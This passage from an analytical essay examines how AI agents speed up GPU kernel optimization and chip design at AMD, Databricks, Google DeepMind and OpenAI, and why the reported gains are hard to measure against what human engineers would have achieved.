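AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, so a gain this large in mid-2026 suggests that the chip's software for these newer models was still far from mature. For MiniMax-M3, the original attention code processed tokens in blocks of 128, which worked on many chips but suited AMD's matrix units poorly. GEAK split the blocks into smaller pieces. More specialists in AMD chips could also have made such improvements.

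AMD ran these tests on its own products and warns that the results apply to particular workloads. The agent's gains on single kernels also depended on how well people had already tuned those kernels. The average speedup was 2.2-fold on 15 Triton kernels and 2.7-fold on 16 kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. It was 1.33-fold on already-tuned kernels that dominate real workloads.

Databricks, a data and AI company, has an agent called Proteus that writes separate kernels for particular input sizes. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin report that individual kernels for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B on B200s were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. Li, Khudia and Jin give no speedup for the complete model. The one kernel they describe in detail was at most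 1.6 times as fast as its reference, which is below the advertised range.

That kernel works best for batches of four, and Databricks does not treat it as a replacement for the general version. Engineers rarely have time to write a kernel for every common input size. If AI makes this practical, mature efficiency will rise, but there will also be more kernels to redo for the next chip.

### Engineer time and earlier arrival

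Meta says the time needed to optimize a kernel fell from "weeks to hours", and Google DeepMind says it fell from "weeks of expert effort to days". Google has elsewhere estimated the human effort for the Gemini kernel at several months, so the amount of time saved is uncertain. The maturity lag can also shrink by much less than the engineers' workload does.

Suppose ten engineers each tune one kernel for six weeks, all at the same time. An AI that did all their work in a day would save 60 weeks of labor, but the kernels would arrive less than six weeks earlier.

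Amdahl's law also applies to the lag. If writing kernels accounts for three months of a 12-month lag, writing them instantly would still leave a lag of nine months, and the gain in the lag model would be 9%.

Checking the kernels is one of the steps that remain. Li and colleagues found that Proteus could write many drafts in parallel, but each promising draft had to run alone on a real GPU, more than once. Early measurements were often wrong. One candidate looked fast because it reused compiled code from an earlier attempt. Another looked fast because it replayed a recorded batch of GPU commands as one unit, while the kernel it was compared with launched each command separately. Databricks now keeps some tests hidden and flags speedups above 100-fold as implausible. The speed of these checks now limits how quickly the company can produce kernels it trusts.

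AI can shorten the wait for software much more when a few experts have a long backlog. At five weeks each, Meta's 200 data-preparation operations would take about 1,000 weeks of expert work for one new chip. A team of 20 would need almost a year, which is most of the time until the next hardware generation. This estimate is probably too high because many of the operations are simple, but agents working on all of them at once could remove most of the wait.

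AMD writes that GEAK gets new models running well on its chips sooner, but gives no times. Measuring this directly would require the dates on which successive chips reached mature efficiency, before and after a company adopted AI tools. Google DeepMind, AMD and Databricks don't give those dates.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published figures on a much wider range of work, which help show how far agents can replace engineers. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them, up from 23% in March. The success rate was highest for monitoring training runs, at 79%, and was only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

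Serving code includes kernels, but also the software that groups requests, manages memory and spreads a model over many chips, so the 25% is not a success rate for kernels. It is more relevant to the work of making an existing kernel run reliably inside a large system.

The agents that beat FlashAttention-4 had an easier problem in one respect, because a program could test and time every attempt. A low success rate matters less when there is a reliable test. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, five attempts would have a 76% chance of producing at least one success. The true figure would be lower because real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. A test for an entire serving system is also harder to write than a test for one kernel.

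If agents did a quarter of the tasks without taking any of people's time, and people needed as long as before for the rest, a team could do a third more work. Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, which would increase the gain, but people lose time finding and repairing failed attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same main title, reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

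OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict. It also names computing power as a limit. Money for agents seems less likely to be one, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents per day. The overall completion rate doubled in seven months, so the 25% figure may soon be out of date.

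### AI in chip design

Agents that improve kernels can often improve chips too, because engineers describe circuits in code. A better circuit can raise peak throughput, and with it the ceiling on software gains, and faster design work could bring the next chip sooner. In takeoff models, if the chip frontier keeps moving faster, a one-time gain can become a lasting increase in the growth rate.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a chip was a small change that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. Google's engineers checked that the change was correct and included it in an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much power or chip area this saved. Standard design software found the same simplification at a later stage, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

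Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design by May 2026. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes one of the agent's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into its next-generation TPUs. The company again gives no figure for the gain, but it reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months.

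OpenAI's models have improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for inference, and OpenAI has since applied the same approach to AMD's hardware. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the AI-assisted Jalapeño project took half the industry's typical development time, but this doesn't show how long the same team would have taken without AI.

*OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models helped fit about a year of the GPU's development into less than five months. PPA stands for power, performance and area, so a 14% gain could be lower power use or a smaller circuit, and the GPU is not necessarily 14% faster. If the whole gain were in speed, it would equal about five months of progress at the 36% per year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips.

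AI would change the growth rate only if it found another such gain in every generation, beyond what the designers would have achieved anyway. With a new generation every 18 months, an extra 14% each time would raise annual growth from 36% to 48%.

Faster design shortens only part of the time between chips. If design takes 18 months, and manufacturing and testing take another 12, halving the design time cuts the total from 30 months to 21.

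An earlier dispute shows that such claims can be hard to check. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to arrange components on a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits it with inspiring a new line of research. But Google didn't release the TPU designs behind its results, so outsiders couldn't fully reproduce them. When researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's code on modern public designs, an older search method and commercial software both outperformed it. Google disputes that comparison. No figures have been published for the circuits that AlphaEvolve changed, so outsiders have even less to check.

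### Published successes and missing comparisons

Companies have little reason to publish the kernels their agents failed to improve. METR (2026) describes the same survivorship bias in public efforts to speed up model training, which record the ideas that worked but not failed attempts by people and agents. The average published speedup is therefore probably higher than what an agent achieves on a typical kernel.

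Companies also seldom say what their engineers would have achieved in the same time, so readers can't tell how much of a reported gain AI added. Suppose a company reports that AI made a kernel 30% faster than before. If engineers would have found the same improvement six months later, AI has added less than 4% on average over a chip's four-year life. If nobody would otherwise have worked on that kernel, AI has added the full 30% for all four years.

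Estimates of what people would have done are rare. One comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Its preliminary runs with AI agents cost more than $10,000 and gave an "expenditure horizon" of $0–3,000, which means the agents did worse than people would have at that budget. The contest rewards better training methods as well as faster kernels, so the result may not hold for kernels alone.

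A randomized experiment can make the comparison more directly. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measured the difference between the models but not how much either adds to an engineer's own work. AI companies may find it increasingly hard to compare work with and without AI, since the median researcher at OpenAI was already using coding agents every day by August 2026.
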